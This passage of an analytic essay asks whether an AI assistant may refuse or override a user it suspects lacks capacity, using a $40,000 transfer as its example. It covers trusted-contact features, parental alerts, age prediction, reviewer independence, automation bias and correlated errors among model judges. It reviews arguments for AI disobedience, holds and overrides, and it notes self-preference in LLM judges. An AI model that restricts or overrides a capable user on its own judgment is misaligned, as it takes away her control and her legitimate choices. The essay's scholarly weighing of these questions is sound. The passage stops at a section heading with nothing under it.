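A broker can also call a customer's trusted contact to ask about the customer's health or warn of possible exploitation. Rule 4512 requires firms to make reasonable efforts to get the name of a trusted contact for each individual customer's account. Naming a contact doesn't give that person a power of attorney or the ability to make transactions, according to AltsWire's *FINRA proposes changes to combat fraud and protect senior investors*. The user could likewise name her sister as someone for the agent to call, without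 giving her sister any authority to act for her.

In a 2024 survey that InvestmentNews cites from FINRA's filing, 42% of investors had named a trusted contact, up from 38% in 2021. Nearly half of those without one said they would name one if asked, which suggests that much of the gap comes from firms not asking, or from customers forgetting that they were asked. FINRA has proposed letting firms use the more familiar term "emergency contact" and letting customers name one person for all their accounts at a firm.

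### OpenAI's Trusted Contact

OpenAI began offering adults something similar on 7 May 2026. The steps below come from OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) and its help page, OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*:

1. The user names one adult in her settings. The feature is optional.
2. That person receives an invitation explaining the role and must accept it within a week.
3. Automated systems look for conversations in which the user may be talking about suicide in a way that indicates a serious safety concern.
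4. If they find one, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify her contact. It also encourages her to get in touch with the contact herself and suggests how to begin.
5. A small team of trained people reviews the conversation. OpenAI aims to finish this review in under an hour.
6. If the reviewers think the situation may be serious, the contact receives a short notice saying that suicide came up in a potentially worrying way and encouraging them to check in. The notice includes no transcripts or details of the chat.

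Three parts of this design would suit an assistant that suspected incapacity. The user chooses the contact while she is well, much as a principal can name her own doctor to certify her incapacity under a springing power of attorney. She hears about the concern before anyone else does. People review the concern before any notice goes out, although a company's own reviewers may not be independent enough. The contact learns enough to call her but gains no control over her account.

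However, Trusted Contact doesn't cover incapacity. In May, OpenAI described the trigger as talk of self-harm, while the later help page refers to suicide. Neither description would cover a cheerful woman sending $40,000 to a stranger. The feature is unavailable on business and school accounts, and OpenAI stresses that it isn't an emergency service.

Some of the design would need to change if the concern were exploitation. Telling the user first is fair to her, but it would also alert a swindler who is coaching her by phone. A user can name only one contact, so if that person is taking her money, the notice would go to them, whereas a broker can choose not to notify a contact it suspects.

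The user can remove her contact at any time. This keeps her in charge, but it also lets someone in a crisis or under a swindler's influence turn off the safeguard when they need it. OpenAI says the contact receives a brief notice of the removal, which reduces the risk a little, since a sister who got an unexpected notice might call to ask why. Preventing removal would protect some users, but the company would override a capable adult's choice about who hears of her troubles.

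The feature also works only for people who have found it. As of September 2026, an NPR reporter, her editor and several other users they asked had never seen a prompt about it. A colleague opened a new account and completed the set-up without seeing any mention of Trusted Contact. When she asked about it in voice mode, ChatGPT at first suggested that she was thinking of another app. OpenAI said that the feature wasn't yet available in voice mode, and that ChatGPT "may" suggest setting it up when a user seems to be struggling in a typed chat.

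A crisis is a poor time to start setting up an emergency contact. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that ideally everyone would be offered the feature before an emergency. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside found the steps simple but thought they might be harder for someone very upset. In focus groups that she and her colleagues ran, people who had lived with suicidal thoughts said they wanted to set up such a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, another psychologist, pointed out that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden, which may make them reluctant to name anyone.

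NPR's check covered only a handful of people. OpenAI told NPR it had seen "good adoption" but gave no figures. The company appears not to have published how many notices it has sent, how many were mistaken, or how often its reviewers meet the one-hour target.

### Alerts to parents

OpenAI has offered alerts to parents since September 2025, and outsiders have tested the feature. A parent who links their account to a teenager's receives a notice if ChatGPT's systems detect signs of serious risk. The alerts first covered suicide, self-harm and violence, and OpenAI added eating disorders when it launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026.

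In one of the two kinds of test that Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports, testers opened more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's account, and posed as four teenagers in crisis for between five minutes and an hour. One persona, a 14-year-old, asked outright for a plan to end her life. No parent's account received an alert.

The other test used accounts with weeks of difficult conversations behind them:

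| | Before the August launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 990 | 450 |
| Prompts that psychiatrists had judged to need a crisis resource | 541 | 251 |
| Alerts to the parent | 2 | 2 |
| When they arrived | 3 hours and 3 days after the first serious disclosure | Within an hour of testing on those topics |

Common Sense Media infers that the alerts depend on an account's accumulated history more than on how serious a message is. If so, a teenager who had spent months using ChatGPT for homework and then disclosed a crisis for the first time might get little protection.

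OpenAI disputes the findings. It told Common Sense Media that alerts work only after accounts have been linked for about three hours, and that some of the new accounts hadn't been linked that long. In Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026), a company representative said that the delay comes from checks on the parent's identity and that OpenAI had committed to sending alerts within an hour once accounts were linked. Common Sense Media replied that other accounts had been linked for more than three hours and still produced no alerts.

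Those other accounts are the strongest evidence against the alerts. The ratio of two alerts to 450 prompts overstates the failure, because one alert can reasonably cover many messages about the same crisis, and a parent wouldn't need 251 of them. The tests also didn't measure false alarms. To measure those, testers would have to hold hundreds of harmless conversations, about a sad novel or a biology lesson on poisons for example, and count the alerts. An incapacity alert would need to be tested for both missed cases and false alarms, since a system that never sent an alert would raise no false alarms but would miss every incapacitated user.

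Faster alerts are possible. Common Sense Media reports that some AI mental health apps made for teenagers phoned a parent or guardian within 15 minutes of a similar disclosure. But a parent already has legal authority over a 14-year-old, so the call changes little about who can make decisions. The user's sister has no such authority, and a call to her about the user's mental state could be the first step towards getting it.

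### When software guesses a user's age

Age prediction comes closer to a finding about the user herself. OpenAI said in January 2026 that it would automatically move people it judged to be under 18 into a restricted version of ChatGPT. A machine-learning model estimates age from the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, when and how she uses ChatGPT, and what she talks about. Users it classes as teenagers get a sensitive-content filter that they can't turn off.

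The restricted version also changes how ChatGPT behaves. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should act, has a section on users under 18. As Common Sense Media quotes it, with these users the model should not suggest that it has personal feelings, claim to be conscious, or take part in first-person sexual or violent roleplay, even if it is not explicit. An adult whom the software mistakes for a teenager would presumably be treated the same way.

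She can lift the restriction by proving her age through an outside identity service, but it applies until she does. Under the 2023 American health-care act, by contrast, a patient who objects normally keeps the right to decide in the meantime.

Requiring users to prove their age is easier to defend than requiring them to prove their mental capacity, because a passport settles the question of age in a minute and the restriction is mild. If an assistant restricted a user's payments because it guessed that she couldn't weigh a $40,000 transfer, she would have no similar document to show. She would need something like a doctor's examination to prove the assistant wrong, and would probably have to wait for it.

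The software can also fail to identify the people it is meant to detect. Common Sense Media registered accounts to adults and tested them repeatedly over many days. None switched to the teenage version, even after testers told ChatGPT that they were 13 and it acknowledged this. Apparently, one part of a system can have relevant information that another part doesn't use. An assistant might chat with a user about her new dementia diagnosis while its payment tool keeps processing payments as before.

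### Comparing the arrangements

| Arrangement | Who detects the problem | Who reviews it | Who is told | What the agent gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer under Model Rule 1.14 | The lawyer | Nobody, unless the lawyer asks a court for a guardian | The client, and people who can help protect her | Permission to disclose some confidences and seek help |
| Broker under FINRA's rules | The firm | The firm, then a state agency or court for longer holds | People authorised on the account and the trusted contact, unless the firm suspects them | Power to delay a payment or trade |
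| Trusted Contact | Software | OpenAI's trained reviewers | The user, then her contact | Permission to send a short notice |
| Parental alerts | Software | OpenAI | The linked parent | Permission to send a short notice |
| Age prediction | Software | An outside identity service, if the user contests the result | The user | Power to restrict content |

None of these agents can make the user's decisions for her, but the broker and the age-prediction system do restrict what she can do. A broker's hold expires on a fixed date unless the firm meets the conditions for extending it, so a customer who does nothing eventually gets her money. An adult whom ChatGPT mistakes for a teenager stays restricted until she proves her age. If an assistant could restrict payments on suspicion until the user proved she was capable, this would be hardest on people who struggle with forms and identity checks, including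 many who are old or ill but able to decide where their money should go.

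## Who could independently review an AI system's finding?

Suppose an AI assistant suspects that its user can't weigh a decision to transfer $40,000, and its developer requires a second opinion before the assistant proceeds. The opinion could come from someone the user named in advance, a clinician, a court or public body, the developer's own staff, or another AI model. Its value depends largely on how often the reviewer would make the same mistakes as the assistant.

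### What a second opinion adds

In the earlier example, a detector with 95% sensitivity and specificity checked a million users and produced 950 correct flags and 49,950 false ones. Suppose a second, equally accurate reviewer, whose errors are unrelated to the detector's, checks every flag. It confirms about 903 of the correct flags and 2,498 of the false ones. About 27% of the confirmed flags are correct, compared with 1.9% before the review, but the reviewer also wrongly clears about 47 people who lack capacity.

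Now suppose the reviewer wrongly confirms half of the false flags, perhaps because it finds the detector's explanation convincing. That leaves 24,975 false flags, and only about 3.5% of the confirmed flags are right. The reviewer could still be 95% accurate across all million users, but its confirmations are unreliable because it tends to be wrong about the same people as the detector.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers accept the same false claim. If the false claim is that a capable user lacks capacity, the share of capable users whom both checkers wrongly flag is:

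p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two false-positive rates, and ρ is the correlation between the checkers' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated. When both rates are 5%, the formula becomes 0.0025 + 0.0475ρ. For the reviewer who confirms half of the false flags, ρ is about 0.47.

An independent reviewer has separate evidence about the user and doesn't tend to make the same mistakes as the assistant. Using a different person or system doesn't guarantee either. A doctor who reads only the assistant's log has no separate evidence, and two models from different companies may misread the same message in the same way. Shared interests also undermine independence, because reviewers who both fear a lawsuit will tend to err in the same direction.

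| Reviewer | Stake in the outcome | Competence | Evidence apart from the assistant's account | Speed | Cost to privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person the user named | May inherit from her or control her affairs | Knows her, but usually has no training | Can talk to her and see how she is living | Minutes to days | Someone she knows learns her private business |
| Clinician | Small, unless an interested party hires them | Trained, but clinicians disagree about borderline cases | Can examine her and read her medical records | Days to weeks | A professional learns about her health and money |
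| Court or public body | Smallest | Depends on the experts it hears from | Can demand records and reports | Weeks to months | Officials and the other parties read her file |
| Developer's staff | Their employer could lose a lawsuit or a customer | Trained to review alerts, but don't know her | Often none | Possibly under an hour | Strangers read her conversations |
| Second AI model | Its developer may have the same interests | Largely untested on live decisions | Only what someone gives it | Seconds | Low, unless another company receives her data |

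### Relatives and friends

If the user named her sister, the sister could phone her within the hour, hear whether she sounded like herself and ask about the man. The sister would also know whether the user had always been generous with money. She wouldn't need the assistant's log for any of this. But the sister may expect to inherit the $40,000, and if she already manages some of the user's accounts, her own conduct may need checking.

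Family review can also turn into family control. In *Balancing Safety and Autonomy*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 45 people with cognitive impairment who used health, memory-training and companionship apps with generative AI features. The researchers interviewed 31 directly. For the other 14, most of whom had severe impairment, they interviewed seven doctors and seven relatives.

Some of the apps required a caregiver to be involved before the user could act. One man tried to change the time of a reminder, but the app required a second person's face scan first. Another showed his daughter some advice on his phone because he had read in the app that he shouldn't decide alone, and she told him what to do. A physician said "we choose for him and then tell him what to do next" about one patient who didn't understand some of the options.

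People with mild impairment often resented caregiver review. One said he could decide some things himself but still had to consult his family, and added, "I am an adult, and I should have my own dignity." The accounts of people with severe impairment contained almost no complaints. Meng and colleagues warn against reading this as satisfaction, since those users may have lowered their expectations, left the difficult steps to caregivers or become less able to object. A developer that counted complaints might therefore conclude that caregiver review worked best for people with severe impairment, who are the least able to protest.

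The interviews can't show how often caregivers chose badly. The checkpoints did let people carry on with tasks that might have been unsafe to do alone, and doctors liked having someone accountable. But the apps often asked caregivers to approve the choice itself, not to judge whether the user could make it. A developer that consulted the sister should ask her whether the user seems confused and whether she understands what she is doing. If it asks whether the user should send the money, the sister will probably say no, which will reveal little about the user's capacity.

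The user could also name a reviewer with less to gain, such as an old colleague who isn't in her will and has no access to her accounts. The colleague might know less about her habits, but could still call her and notice if she asked the same question three times.

### Clinicians and courts

A clinician can find things that no transcript contains. An examination might show that the user has an infection that is making her delirious, or that she is hard of hearing and misunderstood the assistant's questions. Such findings are the separate evidence the calculation requires, so a clinician who meets her is much more useful than one who comments on the file. The developer shouldn't choose the clinician case by case, because experts tend to favour the side that hires them.

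The main drawback is delay. A video call could shorten the wait, but it would make it harder for a clinician to rule out that the man is coaching the user from across the room.

A court has less reason than anyone else to care where the $40,000 goes. It can also order people to produce evidence, so it need not accept the assistant's account or the sister's. But judges depend on clinicians' reports, which are often poor. Even the 2023 American health-care act suggests a timetable of up to two weeks for a disputed finding, so courts are better suited to lasting restrictions on what the user can do with her money than to a payment due on Friday. A court case also exposes more of her private life than a phone call does, since her relatives and their lawyers may read about a relationship she had mentioned only to the assistant.

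### The developer's own staff

Company reviewers can be much faster than clinicians or courts. OpenAI, for example, aims to complete Trusted Contact reviews within one hour. Physicians and mental health researchers advised the company on that feature, but it says little about the reviewers' qualifications except that they are specially trained.

The reviewers' employer wants to avoid lawsuits and keep customers, and those same interests could bias the assistant. The reviewers may also have no evidence beyond what the assistant had. If the user dictated her message and the microphone garbled it, they will read the same garbled message. They could correct this by phoning her, but a company that handles thousands of alerts a day has a reason to keep calls short or avoid them.

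A developer could hire an outside firm and pay it the same amount whatever it decides. This would weaken the firm's financial incentive to favor the developer, although the firm would still want its contract renewed. Some users might prefer that company reviewers, rather than relatives, read about private matters such as loneliness, because they won't see those reviewers at family gatherings.

### When people see the computer's answer first

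People who review an AI system's finding may accept it without questioning it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias as a tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them.

Experience reduces reviewers' bias toward accepting an AI's suggestions but doesn't eliminate it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggested ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

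A course on the weaknesses of AI may not be enough either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases, with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% of the participants used the advice, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice for three of the cases. That group's first-choice diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% in the other group.

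The effort it takes to disagree also affects reviewers' decisions. In a 2,784-person experiment cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, participants were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra work. If a company reviewer can confirm a flag with one click but must write a paragraph to reject it, more false flags will get through.

Other studies have found weaker effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, AI advice generally improved performance, and automation bias occurred in about 7% of cases. Time pressure didn't make the bias more frequent, but it appeared to make the resulting errors worse. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four others. The evidence was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs,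 and several of the studies that found the bias used online workers with little reason to check carefully. A psychiatrist who assesses capacity every week may therefore be better at rejecting a false alert than someone working through a queue of them.

Reviewers might be less swayed by the system's conclusion if they judged the case before seeing it. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) tested this with trainee teachers in China. They read classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. One group answered before seeing the AI's recommendation and could then revise their answer, while another saw the recommendation first. When the recommendation was misleading, the group that answered first had 1.9 times the odds of a correct final answer and 60% lower odds of copying the bad advice completely.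 When the recommendation was good, the results were too uncertain to show whether answering first did any harm.

In another trial, doctors who assessed cases before seeing an AI's analysis did no better overall than those who saw the analysis first. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 clinicians diagnose written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, those who saw it second scored 82%, and clinicians without AI scored 75%. The trial was too small to establish whether the 3-point difference was real, but the clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

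The results are compatible if the best order depends on how often the AI is right. The AI in the medical trial did at least as well as the doctors, so the advice they saw early was mostly good. In the example of a million users, 98% of the detector's flags are wrong, so that case is much closer to the one in which trainee teachers saw misleading recommendations. A reviewer should therefore look at the evidence about the user, preferably talk to her, and write down an opinion before reading the assistant's finding.

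A reviewer who decides before seeing the AI's answer won't catch an error that they both make. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) asked people whether two photographs showed the same person. The AI was right 92.5% of the time. In one arrangement, participants decided first and saw the AI's answer only if it disagreed with theirs. They accepted wrong advice in 0.9% of decisions, compared with 2.1% when they saw the advice from the start. But in another 1.9% of decisions they had already made the same mistake as the AI, so nothing prompted them to look again. Overall accuracy was about the same in both arrangements.

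### A second AI model

A second model could review the user's messages in seconds without showing them to another person, but models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while random guessing would have produced a match a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. More accurate models may therefore still be poor checks on one another.

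The overlap can be even greater on legal questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the majority vote didn't always select it.

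Adding more models helps surprisingly little. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of statements relate, such as whether one contradicts the other. Together they provided about as much information as two independent voters. In one set of 1,000 items, all nine were wrong on 51, and when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. By the same measure, human annotators were equivalent to four to six independent voters. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar contrast in forecasting, where the errors of models from three companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people.

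Choosing a reviewer from a different model family gives only modest protection against shared errors. In one of their comparisons, Gorbett and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. The rate at which two models accepted the same false claim fell only from 9.8% within families to 8.9% across them, and it didn't fall at all with another method of reading the models' judgments. The table shows what these correlations, and the average from Kohli's main test, would mean for the million users, assuming that the second model confirms 903 correct flags in every case.

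| Reviewing model | Correlation between errors | False flags it confirms | Confirmed flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 0 | About 2,500 | 27% |
| From a different family | 0.26 | About 14,800 | 5.7% |
| From the same family | 0.36 | About 19,600 | 4.4% |
| Average pair from the nine-model panel | 0.39 | About 21,000 | 4.1% |

The correlations come from tasks such as checking factual claims, so the figures for capacity could be quite different. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) shows how much the overlap depends on the subject. On a set of mathematics problems, all 17 models tested failed together 5.2% of the time, but the 52 models tested on 130 graduate-level science questions never all got the same question wrong. The closest evidence about capacity is the earlier comparison on questions of patient autonomy, in which three older models agreed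 with one another far more than with physicians. That suggests considerable overlap, though newer models may behave differently.

A reviewing model might also favour the assistant's finding because of which model wrote it. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) describes self-preference, a model's tendency to rate its own outputs above those of other models. According to *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), earlier research found a stronger bias in models that were better at recognising their own writing. In *UDA* (2025), however, some models underrated their own answers by up to 38% relative to other judges, while others overrated theirs by as much as 90%.

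The preference can extend to related models. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company. Some apparent favouritism may reflect real differences in quality, and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) discusses several attempts to separate these from bias. If an assistant writes a fluent report explaining why it thinks its user is confused, a model from the same family might judge the report convincing partly because it would have written something similar.

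Removing the assistant's name from the report wouldn't reliably keep a model from favouring its own work. *UDA* reports that large models favoured their own answers more when the answers were anonymous than when the real names appeared, while smaller models showed the opposite pattern. It is safer to withhold the report and give the second model the original messages and transactions.

A second model can be influenced by the first finding even when told to ignore it. Everett and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case independently, even when the clinician had already entered a diagnosis. In a sample of cases where GPT-4 went second, its list included all three of the clinician's suggested diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it went first and hadn't seen them.

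Developers can catch some bad reviews without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues present models with pairs of opposite claims, exactly one of which is true. A developer could ask the reviewing model whether the user is able to weigh this payment and, separately, whether she is unable to. If the model answers yes to both, one answer must be wrong, and the developer can discard the review. But a model that consistently and wrongly calls her incapable would pass this test.

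A second model is more useful for stopping an intervention than for authorising one. If it finds that the user understands the transfer, the assistant has a good reason to reconsider, but someone still needs to talk to her if it agrees that she is incapable. Suppose a model like those on the nine-model panel reviews all the flags, and a clinician with 95% sensitivity and specificity then examines everyone whose flag it confirms. Even if the clinician's errors are unrelated to those of both AI systems, about 857 of the remaining findings would be correct and 1,050 would be false, so more than half of the people all three judged incapable could decide for themselves.

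## Which checks should come before an AI system overrides its user?

Several reviewers can agree and still be wrong, so some conclude that an AI system should never overrule its user and should only decline or ask for help. Others would let it overrule her once an independent assessor has confirmed that she lacks capacity, or let her give it that power in advance, while she is well.

### Three positions on overriding a user

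*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the view that a machine should decline but not override. They think a useful machine must sometimes refuse a command, but that it must give reasons and that people should make the final decision in at least some cases. The person who gave the order can insist if the task is unsafe for her, but not if it endangers bystanders, because they never agreed to the risk. An assistant built this way could refuse to send the $40,000 and show the user that the man's photograph appears under three other names. If she still wanted to risk her own savings, it would have to send the money.

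This position removes most of the conflict of interest. If judging the user incapable never gives the assistant more power, a bias towards that judgment does much less damage.

A user who insists must show that she is authorised to overrule the machine and agree to take on the liability. But someone who doesn't understand the payment can still click "I accept the risk", and her acceptance would mean little. *Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions* (2025), which concerns systems that handle brain data, requires the user to show "genuine understanding" before the system goes ahead. That would protect a confused user better, but the system would have to judge whether her understanding is genuine, which is most of a capacity assessment.

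Slavkovik and colleagues also make an exception for direct and serious harm. If a blind owner tells a robot guide dog to cross on a green light while a driver is running the red, the owner should not be able to force it to go. The exception is sensible, but the robot in this example only has to stand still. It is harder to say whether it should also be allowed to drag its owner back from the kerb. Refusing to transfer money may not be enough to prevent harm, because a user who plainly lacks capacity can phone her bank and send the $40,000 herself.

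*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) would let an agent override a human's command after completing five steps of reasoning, including a mediation process that balances the person's autonomy against safety. It points out that grammar checkers already correct people's errors without asking. But a writer can undo a wrong correction with one keystroke, while a user might need weeks to unlock an account that an agent locked by mistake. The agent also carries out all five steps itself, so a biased agent could complete them all and still make the wrong decision.

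An independent certifier would address that weakness. The argument for certification is that it protects people who can't protect themselves, without letting whoever gains the power decide that they need protection. It comes from the law on powers of attorney and health care. Nobody appears to have worked it out for AI assistants, so applying it to them is a proposal. Relying on human assessors would also bring delays and mistakes.

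The case for advance permission rests on the user's own choice. A capable adult can already give a human agent immediate authority over her money, and she may prefer an assistant that can act at 3 a.m. on a Sunday to one that waits for a doctor. No published work appears to argue for giving an AI system such authority over a user who objects. One problem specific to AI systems is that the developer may replace the model behind the assistant several times in five years, whereas a human agent, such as the user's sister, would still be the same person.

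These positions conflict less than they seem to, because an override can range from a one-day delay to control of all the user's money. A brief delay, like a broker's hold, needs much less evidence than taking that control.

### How sure does the assistant need to be?

Let D be the loss that a correct intervention prevents, W the harm that a mistaken one does, and p the probability that intervening is correct. On average, intervening prevents p × D of loss and does (1 − p) × W of harm. It is worthwhile when the first amount is larger, which happens when p is above this threshold:

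p* = W/(W + D)

The table applies the formula to the $40,000 payment. The values of W are illustrative.

| Intervention | Harm if mistaken (W) | Threshold (p*) |
|---|---|---|
| One-day hold | $500 | 1.2% |
| Four-week hold, at $500 a day | $14,000 | 26% |
| Taking over the account | $60,000 | 60% |

Taking over the account can do more than $40,000 of harm because the user would lose control of all her money, might miss other payments, and might have to go to court to get control back.

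If every payment by an incapable user would be lost, the 1.9% chance of incapacity after the detector's flag in the earlier example is enough to justify a one-day hold. The 49% chance after the user's remark about her late husband is still too low for a takeover, but the 94% chance after she fails to name the recipient is high enough.

A low threshold can still be hard on capable users. Holding all 50,900 flagged payments for a day would prevent up to $38 million of losses and do about $25 million of harm. The benefit is larger on these totals, but 49,950 capable people would bear the harm without benefiting. This is a good reason to question the user before holding her payment, and to hold it only if she has agreed to such holds.

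The probability in the formula is also lower than the chance that she lacks capacity, since the payment may be harmless even if she does. If there is a 70% chance that she lacks capacity and, in that case, an 80% chance that the man is a swindler, the probability that intervening is correct is only 56%, which is below the threshold for a takeover. A hold also prevents a loss only if someone discovers the problem before the hold ends. If that happens half the time, the one-day hold prevents $20,000 of losses on average and its threshold doubles to 2.4%.

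Under the formula, a legal standard of proof also implies how harmful one kind of mistake is relative to the other. American courts require clear and convincing evidence to commit someone to a psychiatric hospital, and *Psychiatric Risk Governance Across Jurisdictions* gives more than 75% certainty as an illustration of that standard. A threshold of 75% makes sense if a mistaken intervention does three times as much harm as a correct one prevents. For the $40,000, W would be $120,000. The balance of probabilities, which English courts use for capacity, implies that the two harms are equal.

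The assistant may still estimate all three quantities itself. If its developer sets W for a takeover at $10,000, the threshold falls from 60% to 20%, even though the assistant's opinion of the user hasn't changed. One proposed remedy is for developers to publish a fixed W for each kind of intervention and let users raise it. A user who values her independence more than her savings could then raise W while she is well. For anything longer than a brief hold, an outsider should estimate p.

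### Agreeing in advance to be overruled

Some people with mental illness already agree to let others overrule them later. In a self-binding directive, a person consents in advance to hospital admission or treatment that she expects to refuse during a crisis. People also call these directives Ulysses contracts, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so he could hear the Sirens safely.

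*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analysed written answers from 565 people with bipolar disorder, nearly all of them in the UK. Of these, 82% supported self-binding directives and 12% rejected them. Most supporters said that their thinking became distorted when they were unwell, but 40% of those who rejected the directives considered their thinking valid even then. Support among patients in general may be lower, because only 5.6% of the people on the charity mailing list used for the survey completed it, and the question began by saying that some people think such directives are a good idea.

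Most of these respondents had been hospitalized for their illness and later recovered, so they could compare what they wanted during an episode with what they wanted afterwards. A 74-year-old who fears dementia usually can't make that comparison, so she has less experience to draw on when she decides how her assistant should treat her future objections.

A harder question is whether a directive should bind someone who still has capacity. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* notes that these contracts are usually meant to apply when the patient is most likely still legally competent. *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder* (Gergel and Owen, 2015) avoids binding competent patients by making a directive enforceable only if an assessment at the time finds that the patient lacks capacity to decide about treatment.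 The directive can inform that assessment but can't replace it.

The Netherlands is one of the few countries with specific legislation on self-binding. Under the Dutch text from Officiële Bekendmakingen, the government's official publications service, anyone aged 16 or over who can reasonably assess their own interests may write a directive with the professional responsible for their care. It must state:

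- which circumstances call for compulsory care
- what care professionals may then give, and for how long at most
- when that care must end
- which relatives or friends they should contact
- when the directive itself expires.

An independent doctor or other designated expert must confirm that the person can assess their own interests. The same requirements apply to withdrawing the directive, so someone in a crisis can't cancel it just by saying so. The professional can't enforce it alone either. A psychiatrist who is independent of the care provider and hasn't treated the patient for at least a year writes a medical statement, and a public prosecutor then petitions a judge, who decides.

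These safeguards are slow. Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues (2023) report in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* that authorisation can take more than four weeks. Van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 people for a study with the same title, nearly all of them patients with directives or professionals who had worked with them. One nurse practitioner described a case in which everyone, including the court, agreed that care had to start at once, but authorisation did not come within three days, as it should have. Few patients have directives, and professionals rarely use them to provide compulsory care. Van Melle and colleagues favour a faster route, in which the patient's trusted contact and psychiatrist apply together and a judge hears the patient and rules within 24 hours.

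The interviews also show how hard it can be to tell when a directive applies. One patient's directive allowed "a bit of excitement", but the patient found it difficult to say when excitement became the start of mania. Another patient's sister phoned to warn that things were going badly. The care team had seen the patient the day before and thought nothing was wrong, but within a few weeks it was clear the sister was right.

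A user could avoid some of these disputes by choosing a trigger that anyone can check without judging her state of mind, such as "a payment of more than $5,000 to someone I have never paid before." A trigger like "if I seem confused" still requires the assistant to make the judgment in which it has a conflict of interest.

She should also be able to refuse any hold in advance. Under Dutch psychiatric law, professionals can treat someone against an advance refusal if a mental health condition creates a risk of serious harm and the other legal criteria are met, according to *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making*. But losing $40,000 of her own savings endangers nobody else and usually doesn't endanger her life, so the case for respecting her refusal is stronger.

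### The vice president cannot act alone

Section 4 of the Twenty-Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution covers a case in which a deputy gains power by declaring a superior incapable. The vice president needs the agreement of a majority of the Cabinet, currently 8 of 15 department heads, or of another body that Congress creates by law. Congress has never created one, according to Murrill in *The Twenty-Fifth Amendment and Presidential Inability, Part 5*. Once the vice president and the agreeing group send a written declaration to the leaders of both houses, the vice president immediately becomes acting president.

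The president can reply in writing that no inability exists, and takes back power unless the vice president and a majority of the Cabinet dispute this within four days. Congress then has 21 days to decide, plus up to 48 hours to assemble if it isn't in session. The vice president stays in charge only if two thirds of each house vote by that deadline that the president is unable to serve. Otherwise, power returns to the president.

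If Congress does not act, the president therefore regains power. But the vice president holds power while Congress deliberates, so a mistaken finding could keep a capable president out of power for almost four weeks after the president objects. Under the 2023 health-care act, the patient normally keeps the power during a dispute.

The framers of the Twenty-fifth Amendment knew that the vice president had a conflict of interest. One scholar quoted by the Congressional Research Service thought this made abuse less likely, because an ambitious vice president wouldn't want to look like a usurper. Vice presidents had historically seemed too timid more often than too aggressive. An AI assistant has no political career to protect, so developers can't count on the same restraint. They can copy the amendment's rule that others must agree before the user is overridden, as long as they can see the user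 for themselves, as Cabinet members can see the president.

Nobody had used section 4 when the Congressional Research Service published its report in 2018. Presidents have used section 3, which lets them hand over power voluntarily. In 2007, George W. Bush transferred his powers at 7:09 a.m. for a colonoscopy and took them back at 9:21. Under section 3, the president needs nobody's consent to resume power. Congress expected this to make presidents less reluctant to hand it over, and users might likewise agree to more protection if they knew they could easily end it.

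### The $40,000 payment, check by check

The proposed sequence below combines these models with the rules for lawyers and brokers. Nobody has tested it, and the time limits are only examples.

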